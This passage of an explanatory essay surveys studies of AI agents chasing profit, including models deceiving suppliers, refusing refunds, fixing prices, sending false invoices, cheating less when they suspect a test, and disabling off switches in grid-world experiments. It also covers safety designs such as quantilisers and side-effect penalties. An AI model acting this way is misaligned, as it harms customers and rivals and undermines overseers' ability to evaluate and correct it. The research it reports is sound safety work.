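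Opus 4.6 avoided giving customers refunds. In its review of the year, it listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies and noted that this had saved hundreds of dollars. Opus 5.5 also refused refunds, and Grok 4.7 refused most of them. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that a supplier had forgotten to charge for, and sold stock that it had promised to withdraw. When Grok received the same shipment twice, it didn't tell the supplier, and it wrote in its notes that this was its policy.

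### Price-fixing and broken promises

Andon also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several models keep machines at the same location and can email one another. Each model is scored separately. In July 2026 Andon pitted Claude Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Сизов (2026) reports in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* that all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and that Sol proposed that none should sell below $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

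Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Sol's price cut had reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64. If customers always buy the cheapest drink and the three machines had been sharing them equally, the cut would have nearly tripled Sol's profit. Opus 5 sent Sol an angry email but declined to report it, and then matched the new price. Sol responded by asking the management to fine or disqualify Opus 5. The management was an email address that acknowledged every report and never intervened.

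Opus 5 went on to break 11 agreements, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to Andon's count as reported by TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. These are totals, so a model that made more agreements also had more to break. After abandoning one deal with Kimi K3, Opus 5 kept quiet about it for a week while Kimi K3 faced low prices from both competitors.

Five days before Andon published these results, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be accurate, because Anthropic's figure comes from its standard audits, while Andon's prompt names a single score and its simulation adds competitors and an authority that does nothing.

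Other models behaved quite differently under the same instruction. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price-fixing in five games. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations to collude, while GPT-5.5 always declined. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. These samples are small enough that a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to collude.

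Among Anthropic's later models, Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games, but Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

### Whether cheating paid

When Opus 4.6 came out, it earned far more than its rivals, and TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* partly attributed its profits to bending the rules. Later results make the link between rule-bending and profit much less clear. The table shows each model's average balance over five or six solo runs. The last column also covers conduct in the arena.

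| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival offers, fixed prices, ignored complaints |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deceptive and power-seeking tactics |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
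| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers, avoided refunds, organised a cartel |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, rejected collusion |

The two models with the least recorded misconduct came first and last. GPT-6 Astra earned nearly twice as much as Opus 4.6, so a model does not have to lie to do well at this task. But these models differ in many ways besides honesty, so the comparison doesn't show whether a particular model would have earned less by telling the truth. Testing that would require running the same model with and without an instruction to be honest.

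Price-fixing contributed nothing to these balances because the models played alone, with no rivals to fix prices with. Opus 5's $11,182 comes from these solo runs, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* presents it as the outcome of a competitive year in which the model broke agreements with rival agents, which happened in the arena.

Some of the lies were probably valuable. If a machine sells 20 sodas a day, the 35 cents that Opus 5.5 talked off the price is worth more than $2,500 a year. Refusing refunds brought in much less. Opus 4.6 estimated that it saved hundreds of dollars this way, and it typically finished the year with about $8,000. A maximiser would do both, since it has no reason to pass up a small gain, but a business owner might well decide that refusing refunds wasn't worth annoying customers.

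The leading models all worked steadily throughout the year and bought at low prices. Andon notes that they got those prices either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. Lying while bargaining doesn't make up for doing the rest of the job badly. Fable 5 returned to deceptive tactics that Opus 4.8 had largely dropped, yet it earned less than Opus 4.7 however much reasoning Andon allowed it.

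Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 showed none of the earlier models' deception and earned much less. It lost money mainly for reasons other than its honesty. It sent about thirty times as much to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run. It also paid suppliers roughly twice what Opus 4.7 did, perhaps partly because it didn't bluff.

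Models can also behave well for different reasons. When Opus 4.8 refused to join a cartel, its reasoning tended to be about getting caught or breaking the simulation's rules. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Fable 5 would lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon tried to get it to. Andon tentatively suggests that these limits depend on how easily someone could detect the behaviour rather than how much harm it would do. If so, a maximiser that expected a penalty for being caught would observe the same limits, and the limits would disappear wherever nobody was watching. A single set of simulations is weak evidence for this, as Andon warns.

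### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it thinks its situation is simulated. In one run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation anyway. Some of the misconduct may be a model playing to win what it takes to be a game, which would make these results a poor guide to how it would treat real customers. Lukas Petersson of Andon doesn't find this reassuring because, as TechFeed reports his argument, nobody has shown that models can tell a benchmark from a real business as reliably as people can tell a video game from life.

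Suspicion can also make a model more cautious. In *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the Chinese outlet 新智元 describes Andon's results for Claude Fable 5.2, which spent the simulated year wondering whether it was in a test. It recalled from the benchmark's paper that every product had a reference price and a set sensitivity to price changes. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy and customer complaints as possible traps. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts and paid about 40% more than others for the same goods. It finished twelfth with $9,628, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484. Andon thought the model's caution explained only part of its poor result.

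*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the belief changes Fable 5.2's conduct. In an environment built to tempt it into a shortcut, the model cheated in 34% of attempts. It cheated in 7% when a line was added stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the gap for Fable 5.2 is large.

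Anthropic has looked for the same thing inside its models, using tools that read their internal activity to estimate how often awareness of being in a test shaped a choice. The estimated share of audit transcripts where this happened rose from 32% for Opus 5 to 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, the sibling of Fable 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the company says little about how the awareness changed what the model did, or in which direction.

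In Andon's simulations, a model may cheat customers more than it would cheat real ones if it takes them to be fictional, or less if it suspects that it is being tested.

### Real money, real customers

In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven leading models $300 and a computer to run a real business, and told them to "make as much money as possible". After 72 hours none of them had earned anything, but several had caused trouble for other people. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent so much email that its providers blocked it. It then switched to sending invoices, and billed strangers $12,431 for work it had never done. Bottleneck cancelled the invoices at once. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam.

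These were real people, so misconduct in pursuit of money also happens outside simulations. We don't know whether the agents believed the people were real. The invoices also show that an agent told to make as much money as possible can badly misjudge how to do it. Nobody paid, and a company that bills strangers for nothing will soon lose its payment account.

Andon Labs' next benchmark, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, had more rules and much less misconduct. It asked three models to invent their own businesses and compete for the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 apiece and no human help. They could not send unsolicited messages, and they had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a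 chatbot.

All 15 businesses lost money, as Andon's own figures confirm.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first among the 15 agents without selling anything, though an agent that spent nothing would have beaten them all. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and asked for human help 21 times. It applied the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. Andon concluded that it had won by calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy.

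Here, unusually, a maximiser and a restrained agent would have done the same thing. If every available plan is expected to lose money, a maximiser stops, just as the mower parks when another check would lower its score overall. Astra's caution in these three days therefore gives little indication of what it would do with a business that made money.

Fable 5.2 tried harder to sell. It took in $697.91 from 11 sales, mostly of same-day funeral programmes and energy-code reports for builders. Judging by its losses, it spent about $1,711, or $156 per sale, while the average sale brought in $63. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with a typical 4% for businesses run by humans. With a 4% rate and the same spending, it would have nearly broken even.

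Fable 5.2 also refused to invent a date of birth when a sign-up form asked for one, calling it "a false statement about identity". Gemini 4 Neon made up birth dates twice and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Neon still finished last, so here too, willingness to cut corners did not go with higher profits.

An agent's behaviour may change once it starts losing money. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues (2026) ran simulated economies of small businesses in which AI agents often went bankrupt. They found that the pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent chooses, and that the tools offering a way to recover were often harmful, such as dark-web services. The researchers supplied those tools, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would look for them on their own. Even so, it suggests a weakness in tests that only observe agents while business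 is going well.

### Gathering without limit

Open-ended accumulation is the most important of the three behaviours to the argument, but it has the least evidence. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He and colleagues, 2025) looked for early signs of it. The study used written scenarios that gave each model a goal and a chance to pursue instrumental goals, and compared models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained on human feedback. In one case, a model asked to make money set about copying itself. Omohundro predicted this kind of step, but one step in a written scenario is far from showing that a model would keep acquiring things.

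When running vending machines, Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Opus 5 started wholesaling without being told to, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Both models sought control over other agents because control would raise their balances. This is exactly the kind of instrumental reasoning the argument describes, and the developers had not built either model as a maximiser.

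Vending-Bench 2 can't show how far such a model would go, because the simulation ends after a year and a single machine can sell only so much. The model is also told to reach the largest possible balance, so earning all it can is following instructions, and the misconduct lies in its methods. To test whether a model accumulates more than it was told to, a researcher could ask for a balance of exactly $5,000 and see whether the model stopped there. *BioBlue* set targets of this kind, but its failures look more like models stuck in a pattern than models trying to get more.

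The agents running real businesses had an open-ended goal and could pursue it anywhere in the economy, but they accumulated nothing. Bottleneck Labs had seen this before with a single agent. In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, it gave the model a phone app with 61 users, $350 and the instruction to "Grow this business as much as possible, now". After a day and 1,129 tool calls, the app had 66 users and the agent had $250.50.

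This is weak evidence of restraint, because Fable 5.2 spent its money trying to grow and never made a profit it could have reinvested. The idle time in Bottleneck's second experiment is harder to reconcile with relentless optimisation. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the run, although it could still have made money and nobody had told it to rest. Meta's Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

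## Ways to build an agent that does less than the maximum

The argument's first premise is that the agent always takes the plan with the highest expected score. A designer who can't write down a complete objective could instead change how the agent chooses between plans, or lower its score when it disturbs the world. Most of these designs exist only as mathematics or as programs for tiny simulated worlds, so we know more about their logic than about how they would work in a language model.

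### Accepting anything good enough

A satisficer accepts any option that reaches a set threshold. Herbert Simon used the word for how people choose when they can't compare everything. If the owner sets the threshold at 100 square metres, the mower can cut a third of the front lawn and park. It could also drive across the tulips to the back lawn, or hire twenty gardeners to mow the whole street. All three plans reach the threshold, so the rule gives no reason to prefer one to another.

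The mower's choice then depends on something outside the rule, such as the order in which it considers plans. If it starts with short and familiar plans, it will probably settle on the front lawn and never consider the tulips, but if it starts with others, it may settle on a much worse one.

If the threshold is an *expected* 100 square metres, the mower can meet it with a one-in-a-million chance of cutting 100 square kilometres. The owner can prevent this by counting no more than 100 square metres from any outcome, which makes that gamble worth almost nothing. The threshold then has to be slightly below 100, because an expected score of the full 100 would require certainty, which leads back to endless checking.

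Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argues that a satisficer able to rewrite its own software can easily reach its threshold by turning itself into a maximiser. A maximiser with the same utility function has an expected score at least as high as the satisficer's, because it never chooses the worse of two plans. If a good plan is hard to find and the software is easy to rewrite, the satisficer can rewrite itself and let the maximiser find the plan.

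A reader of the post described a case where a satisficer can reach its threshold only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally, who needs an expected nine paperclips, appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she turns down the nine. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects 8.5. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser, who would hold out for ten, and this raises her expected total to nine.

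If Sally could choose her whole strategy in advance, she would not need to rewrite anything, because she could plan to refuse the nine. Armstrong accepted this, but replied that such a satisficer would already be behaving like a maximiser. That is true here because only the best strategy reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 8.5, she could either accept or refuse the nine.

The word "want" in Armstrong's title is a little strong. A mower that can cut 100 square metres in the ordinary way has no special reason to become a maximiser, but it also has no reason to avoid becoming one or building one. It could reach its threshold by telling a second machine to cut as much grass as possible, and that machine would carry on after the first one had parked.

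### Choosing at random from the better ordinary plans

Quantilising replaces the threshold with a random choice among ordinary plans. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at MIRI, whose *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. The designer starts with a source of ordinary plans, such as things a person might do, and ranks them by expected score. The agent then picks at random from the top fraction q. If the owner has records of 1,000 days on which people mowed the lawn and sets q at 0.1, the mower copies one of the best 100 days.

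This limits how much harm the agent can do, even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. Let D(a) be the probability that the ordinary source produces plan a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser chooses it. The quantiliser discards everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest so that the probabilities add to 1. No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as before, so

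Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that plan a does, which is never less than zero. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from ordinary plans

If one ordinary plan in 10,000 is disastrous and q is 0.1, the risk of disaster is at most one in 1,000. The risk is that high only if the disastrous plan is among the high scorers. A maximiser choosing from the same plans would pick the disastrous one every time if it had the highest score.

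The table shows what the owner gets in return for more risk. It assumes that ordinary plans cut an average of 2,000 square metres a week and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200.

| Fraction q | Average area per week (m²) | Highest possible risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,351 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 2,533 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001 | 2,673 | 1 in 10 |
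| 0.0001 | 2,792 | certain |

The first tenfold increase in the risk limit gains 351 square metres, and the last gains only 119. An owner who cares about safety would probably stop at the second row.

Taylor also proved that this trade-off is the best available when all you know about the harm is that ordinary behaviour does only a limited amount on average. In that case, according to *Explained simply quantilizers*, no other method gives a higher score for the same worst-case harm. If an agent makes some plan more than 1/q times as likely as usual, that plan could be the one that does all the harm.

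#### Where the limit breaks down

According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilisers do badly when they make repeated choices. Suppose the neighbour's dog escapes only if the mower makes three careless choices in a row, each of which people make one time in a hundred. If the choices are independent, people let the dog out one time in a million. A mower that quantilises each choice separately with q at 0.1 can make each careless choice ten times as likely, so the dog could escape one time in a thousand. That is a thousandfold increase in risk, whereas quantilising the three choices together would increase it at most tenfold.

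Quantilising over complete plans for the day would restore the tenfold limit, but there are far more plans to rank. SatisfIA, a research project on non-maximising agents led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, considers this impractical in complex environments. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm whose running time grows manageably with the size of the problem, but it assumes that the costs are independent, which fails here because the dog escapes only through a combination of choices.

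The source of ordinary plans is just as important. A quantiliser can't choose a plan its source never produces, so a mower that copies people will not discover a new way to mow. If the source consists of random motor commands, even the best tenth may be useless. MIRI hoped that a quantiliser would avoid handing its work to a maximiser, because the source would rarely produce such a plan. That seemed reasonable in 2015, but people now routinely tell AI agents to make as much money as possible, and a quantiliser that copied today's business owners might do the same.

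The bound also needs a limit on how far the score can *underestimate* a plan. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, splits what the designer wants into the score the agent receives and everything the score leaves out. Quantilising gives the best guarantee if the part left out can add only a limited amount of value, but if that part can add or subtract any amount, only plain imitation has a guarantee. Suppose most ordinary days bring the owner great pleasure that the score ignores, enough to make up for a few terrible days. The top tenth of days by score might contain all the terrible ones and too few of the good ones to make up for them.

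Carey tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In the first, a reinforcement learning agent had to drive a car out of a valley but earned points for being far to the right, so it stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. In the second, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points forever, which the designer didn't want.

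The quantilisers learned from the highest-scoring human attempts, and did better than the reinforcement learning agents at all three tasks. A quantiliser with q at 0.01 also hopped much better than an agent that imitated every attempt, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving and at pinball, the only task where the theory guaranteed anything. One possible reason is a shortage of examples, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games was about four games.

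#### Quantilisers made from language models

A language model can supply the ordinary plans, which makes quantilising easy to approximate. Best-of-n sampling, where a reward model picks the best of n answers, similarly limits how much more likely any answer can become. The chance that a particular answer appears among ten samples is at most ten times its chance of appearing in one, so choosing the best of ten can't make any answer more than ten times as likely. But the limit weakens as n grows, and choosing the best of 1,000 can make a bad answer up to 1,000 times as likely.

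*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tries to make large values of n safer by subtracting a penalty from the score. The penalty is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones, where the reward model is less reliable. This could exclude strange answers that score well by mistake, but it would also exclude unusual answers that deserve their scores.

Training a model to quantilise by itself is different from sampling many answers from a model. Forethought, a research organisation, called training a quantiliser an open problem in a 2026 discussion on its newsletter. If developers train a model hard on a score and then sample from it, its "ordinary" answers already reflect the pressure to score highly, and the limit applies only to the extra risk from sampling.

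### Aiming for a range

Heitzig's group gives the agent an *aspiration*, a range in which the expected result should fall. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that can handle several quantities at once. The mower's owner might ask for between 300 and 400 square metres of cut grass, using at most one battery charge. The mower does not combine these quantities into a single score, so it can't make up for missing the limit on one by getting more of the other.

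The simplest version for a single quantity aims at one number. Suppose the owner wants an average of 400 square metres mown. Mowing the front lawn gives 300 and mowing the back lawn gives an expected 410. If the mower chooses the back lawn with probability 10/11 and the front lawn otherwise, the average is exactly 400.

After each step, the mower adjusts its target to what is still possible. Suppose there is an even chance of rain. The mower could cut anything from 0 to 1,000 square metres in dry weather, and from 0 to 600 in wet weather. On average the range is 0 to 800, and its target of 400 is halfway along it. So the mower aims for halfway in either case, which is 500 if it stays dry and 300 if it rains, and the average is still 400. Dima and colleagues proved that an agent that adjusts its target this way, and has an accurate model of the world, always meets a feasible target on average.

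However, an agent can meet its target on average even when the possible outcomes are terrible. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent asked to return the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. The agent could choose at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set so that the expected temperature is exactly right. The group therefore has the agent prefer moderate actions and use separate safety criteria to choose between the many acceptable plans.

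Good criteria are hard to write. In one of SatisfIA's examples, an agent has a week to collect exactly fourteen apples and can pick or eat up to six a day. The researchers tried two rules, each of which looked only one step ahead. The first kept the number of apples still needed away from the limits of what was possible, and the agent picked the maximum on the first two days. The second penalised large daily harvests, and the agent did nothing for four days, picked two apples on the fifth and had to pick six on each of the last two.

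A more far-sighted criterion is *disordering potential*, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future. In a world without chance, this is roughly the logarithm of the number of futures it could bring about. A mower locked in the shed has one future and scores 0. A mower loose in the garden with a million possible routes scores about 14, and one with access to a bank account would score much higher. An agent that prefers low scores has a reason to avoid acquiring the second mower and the bank account that a maximiser would seek. Dima and colleagues recommend using such criteria loosely, with some randomness, because a safety criterion can be misspecified too.

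An aspiration can also stop the endless checking. The owner could ask for a success rate between 90% and 99.5% instead of the highest possible chance of finishing the lawn. After one pass, the mower estimates a 99% chance that it has finished. Always checking again would raise that to 99.9%, which is outside the range. Heitzig gives this as the reason for setting the desired probability of success well below 100% in *My lab's small AI safety agenda*. The owner still has to choose the range sensibly. If the top were 95%, a mower that normally succeeded 99% of the time would have to stay in the shed about one Saturday in 25.

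A reader of the same post objected that the real problem is a capable agent with the wrong goal, and that a world that is one-tenth paperclips could be as bad as one that is all paperclips. This objection applies to all the designs so far. Heitzig replied that people might survive in the first world but not in the second. I would find that less reassuring if the tenth included the farmland, but an owner who asks for 400 square metres is asking for far less than a tenth of the world.

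The larger difficulty is fitting such an agent to current AI. SatisfIA assumes a decision algorithm that programmers write by hand, separate from the agent's model of the world, so a single large neural network can't serve as both. The published algorithm also needs the environment's transition probabilities, although Dima and colleagues report promising early experiments with learned values. SatisfIA leaves open how to stop an agent from meeting its aspiration by getting another system to maximise, a loophole that satisficers also have.

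A related proposal drops the fixed aspiration and has the agent gently increase people's power to pursue their own goals. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) found many desirable incentives in a grid-world experiment and several simple theoretical cases. The agent could sometimes refuse to let people pause or destroy it, but only when refusing would increase total human power by its own measure. If that measure is wrong, the agent could refuse even when people are right to stop it.

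### Paying for side effects

Another approach keeps the maximiser but subtracts something when it disturbs the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

task reward − β × d(s; s′)

Here s is the current state of the world, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets how much the difference matters. The designer doesn't have to list tulips, gates or flowerpots, because destroying any of them makes some states impossible to reach again, and the penalty measures this.

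*Relative reachability* is the average loss of access to all possible states:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

|S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state x. R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. (A discounted version gives values in between for states that take longer to reach.)

For example, a garden with three flower beds, each intact or flattened, has eight possible states. While all the beds are intact, the mower can reach any of them. If it flattens the tulips, it can no longer reach the four states in which they are intact, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. If it flattens all three beds, it can reach only the state it is in, and the penalty is 7/8. Mowing has no penalty, because grass grows back. In the earlier example, crossing the tulips gained an expected 4.8 square metres, so any β above 9.6 would make the mower go round them.

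A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent could return to the baseline. Flattening one flower bed incurs the same maximum penalty as flattening three, so a mower that had damaged the tulips would have no reason to spare the roses.

#### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline causes more trouble. If the mower compares the garden with its state when mowing began, it has an incentive to stop other people from changing the garden. For example, it has a reason to stop the owner from picking the tulips, because that would make the original garden unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt to prevent a customer from eating it.

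The mower could instead compare the garden with how it would have looked if the mower had done nothing all day. That removes its reason to interfere with the owner but gives it a reason to undo its own good work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation, and the agent put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

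A third baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Krakovna and colleagues found that this baseline avoided both problems.

| The penalty compares the world with | Sushi test | Vase test |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Agent takes the customer's food | Agent saves the vase |
| What would have happened without the agent | Agent leaves the food alone | Agent usually saves the vase, then puts it back |
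| What would have happened without its latest action | Agent leaves the food alone | Agent saves the vase |

(The first row applies to relative reachability and to the related method below. In the second row, a few versions of the penalty did not put the vase back.)

Even the third baseline depends on what "doing nothing" means. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes and the seats are ruined, so spilling coffee on them adds no penalty. Following the road would be a better default, but someone has to define such a default for each task.

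#### Keeping other goals within reach

Relative reachability treats every state as equally important and, in its exact form, requires a comparison between every pair of them. With twenty objects that can each be intact or broken, there are about a million states and a trillion pairs. *Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, replaces the states with a smaller set of extra goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise an action by how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve those goals:

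penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at extra goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where R is the original reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the scale is the agent's total ability to achieve the extra goals if it does nothing.

The penalty applies to gains as well as losses. Flattening the tulips makes every goal involving tulips harder, and fetching a second mower makes many goals easier, so both actions carry a penalty. This discourages the agent from gathering resources, without anyone having to specify which ones.

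The extra goals don't have to resemble what people want. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random and tested the agent in five small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to reach a target without getting a crate permanently stuck in a corner. Five random goals were enough to keep it from trapping the crate. This works because many goals depend on the same things. A crate stuck in a corner hinders most plans that involve moving about or using the crate.

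The simplest version of AUP failed a test with an off switch. The agent had two steps to disable the switch before being shut down, and disabling it should have brought a large penalty. But an agent that did nothing for one step could still disable the switch on the next, so its abilities looked almost the same whether it acted or waited. With the experiment's discount rate and an extra goal of staying on, the penalty would be 1 instead of 250. Comparing what happens after several steps of inaction restores the larger penalty.

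In a similar test by Krakovna and colleagues, agents penalised only for losses of ability disabled the off switch, while agents penalised for any difference, gain or loss, left it alone. Both kinds of penalty used the world without the agent as the baseline. Staying on is a gain in ability compared with being shut down, so a penalty on losses doesn't cover it.

Setting λ is a compromise between safety and usefulness. In experiments by Turner and colleagues, reaching the target earned 1 point but ended the episode, leaving the agent unable to achieve any of its extra goals. The net reward was therefore 1 − λ, so the agent never finished the job when λ was above 1. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This is sensible if the first useful behaviour is also harmless, but a capable agent might find a harmful plan with an equally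 small penalty.

#### Tests beyond small grids

Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* extended AUP to larger simulated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple patterns of cells grow and interact. AUP reduced side effects in these worlds with little extra computation and without making the agent worse at its task.

Language models need a different approach, because nobody can calculate how well a model could achieve every extra goal. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the extra goals with a group of overseers, which can be smaller models or simple automatic checks. Each overseer scores the agent's proposed action and a cautious default, such as doing nothing or asking a person. The penalty is the sum of the differences between each overseer's two scores. The agent scores each action itself, subtracts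 λ times the penalty, and takes the action with the highest result.

Their method also adjusts λ automatically after each action:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action turned out badly and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of bad outcomes the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 5% and η at 1, each bad outcome raises λ by 0.95 and each acceptable one lowers it by 0.05. Nineteen acceptable outcomes cancel one bad one, so the long-run rate of bad outcomes settles at about one in twenty.

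Overman and Bayati tried this on software repairs, where the overseers constrained a deliberately misaligned agent that was stronger than they were. In text-based games that record unethical choices, the method greatly reduced violations while preserving the agent's reward. In both settings, the rate of violations came close to the chosen target.

This is good evidence that a penalty for departing from a cautious default can work with current models. But the guarantee is about the rate of failure, and the method learns from failures only after someone has noticed them. That suits faulty code, which people can test and replace, but it would help much less against a disaster that can happen only once. The guarantee also requires the default to be safe, so the driver on the winding road still needs a better default than doing nothing.

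Tests of side effects can also pass an agent that avoids damage only because it is bad at the task. A mower that misses the tulips because it can't find the back lawn would pass. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* found that some of the behaviour that looked safe in its grid worlds came from models misunderstanding the task.

### Being unsure what the owner wants

An agent can also maximise while being unsure what it is supposed to maximise. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) studied this in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot has a plan whose value to a person, U, it doesn't know. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off. If the person knows U and allows only plans with a positive value, the three choices are worth

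- acting at once: average of U
- switching off: 0
- letting the person decide: average of max(U, 0)

The third option is never worse than the other two, because the person stops the action when U is negative and allows it when U is positive. It is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative. The robot lets the person control the switch because the person's decision is useful information.

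Suppose the mower estimates that the shortcut across the flower bed is probably worth 5 to the owner, because the plants there look like weeds. If they are tulips, the shortcut is worth −100. The table shows the expected value of each choice, including a case where the owner gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.

| Chance that they are weeds | Cross without asking | Ask an owner who is always right | Ask an owner who is wrong 10% of the time |
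|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −5.5 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 98% | 2.9 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| 99.9% | 4.9 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

In the second row, crossing looks worthwhile, but asking is better still. In the last row, the mower is so confident that asking a perfect owner adds only 0.1, and asking a fallible one makes things worse. So the mower will defer to its owner only while its uncertainty is large compared with the owner's mistakes. If asking takes time, it will stop deferring sooner.

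*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an agent might not defer, one of which is that it might not value learning what the person wants. The result that the agent defers relies on a theorem that free information never makes an expected utility maximiser worse off, on average, by its own estimate. That theorem does not cover every way of making decisions, so combining two safe-looking designs can remove the reason one of them was safe. In the second row, for example, a satisficer with a threshold of 2.5 could cross the flower bed without asking, because 2.9 is already good enough.

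Neth's other reason is that even an agent that values learning may not be certain that it will learn our actual preferences. The owner may be tired, may not have noticed the tulips, or may have been misled by the mower's description of its plan. If the mower starts by ruling out that the owner likes tulips, no answer will teach it otherwise.

Uncertainty may still be useful despite these objections, but the designer has to get the mower's beliefs about its owner roughly right. That may be easier than writing down everything the owner values, but it still takes work. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes how an agent without such uncertainty could treat the people who can take away its options as something to manage, if it preserves those options and understands its overseers well enough. It also notes that the game-playing programs usually cited as warnings did not do this, because they had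 no model of an overseer.

### What restraint costs, and who would pay for it

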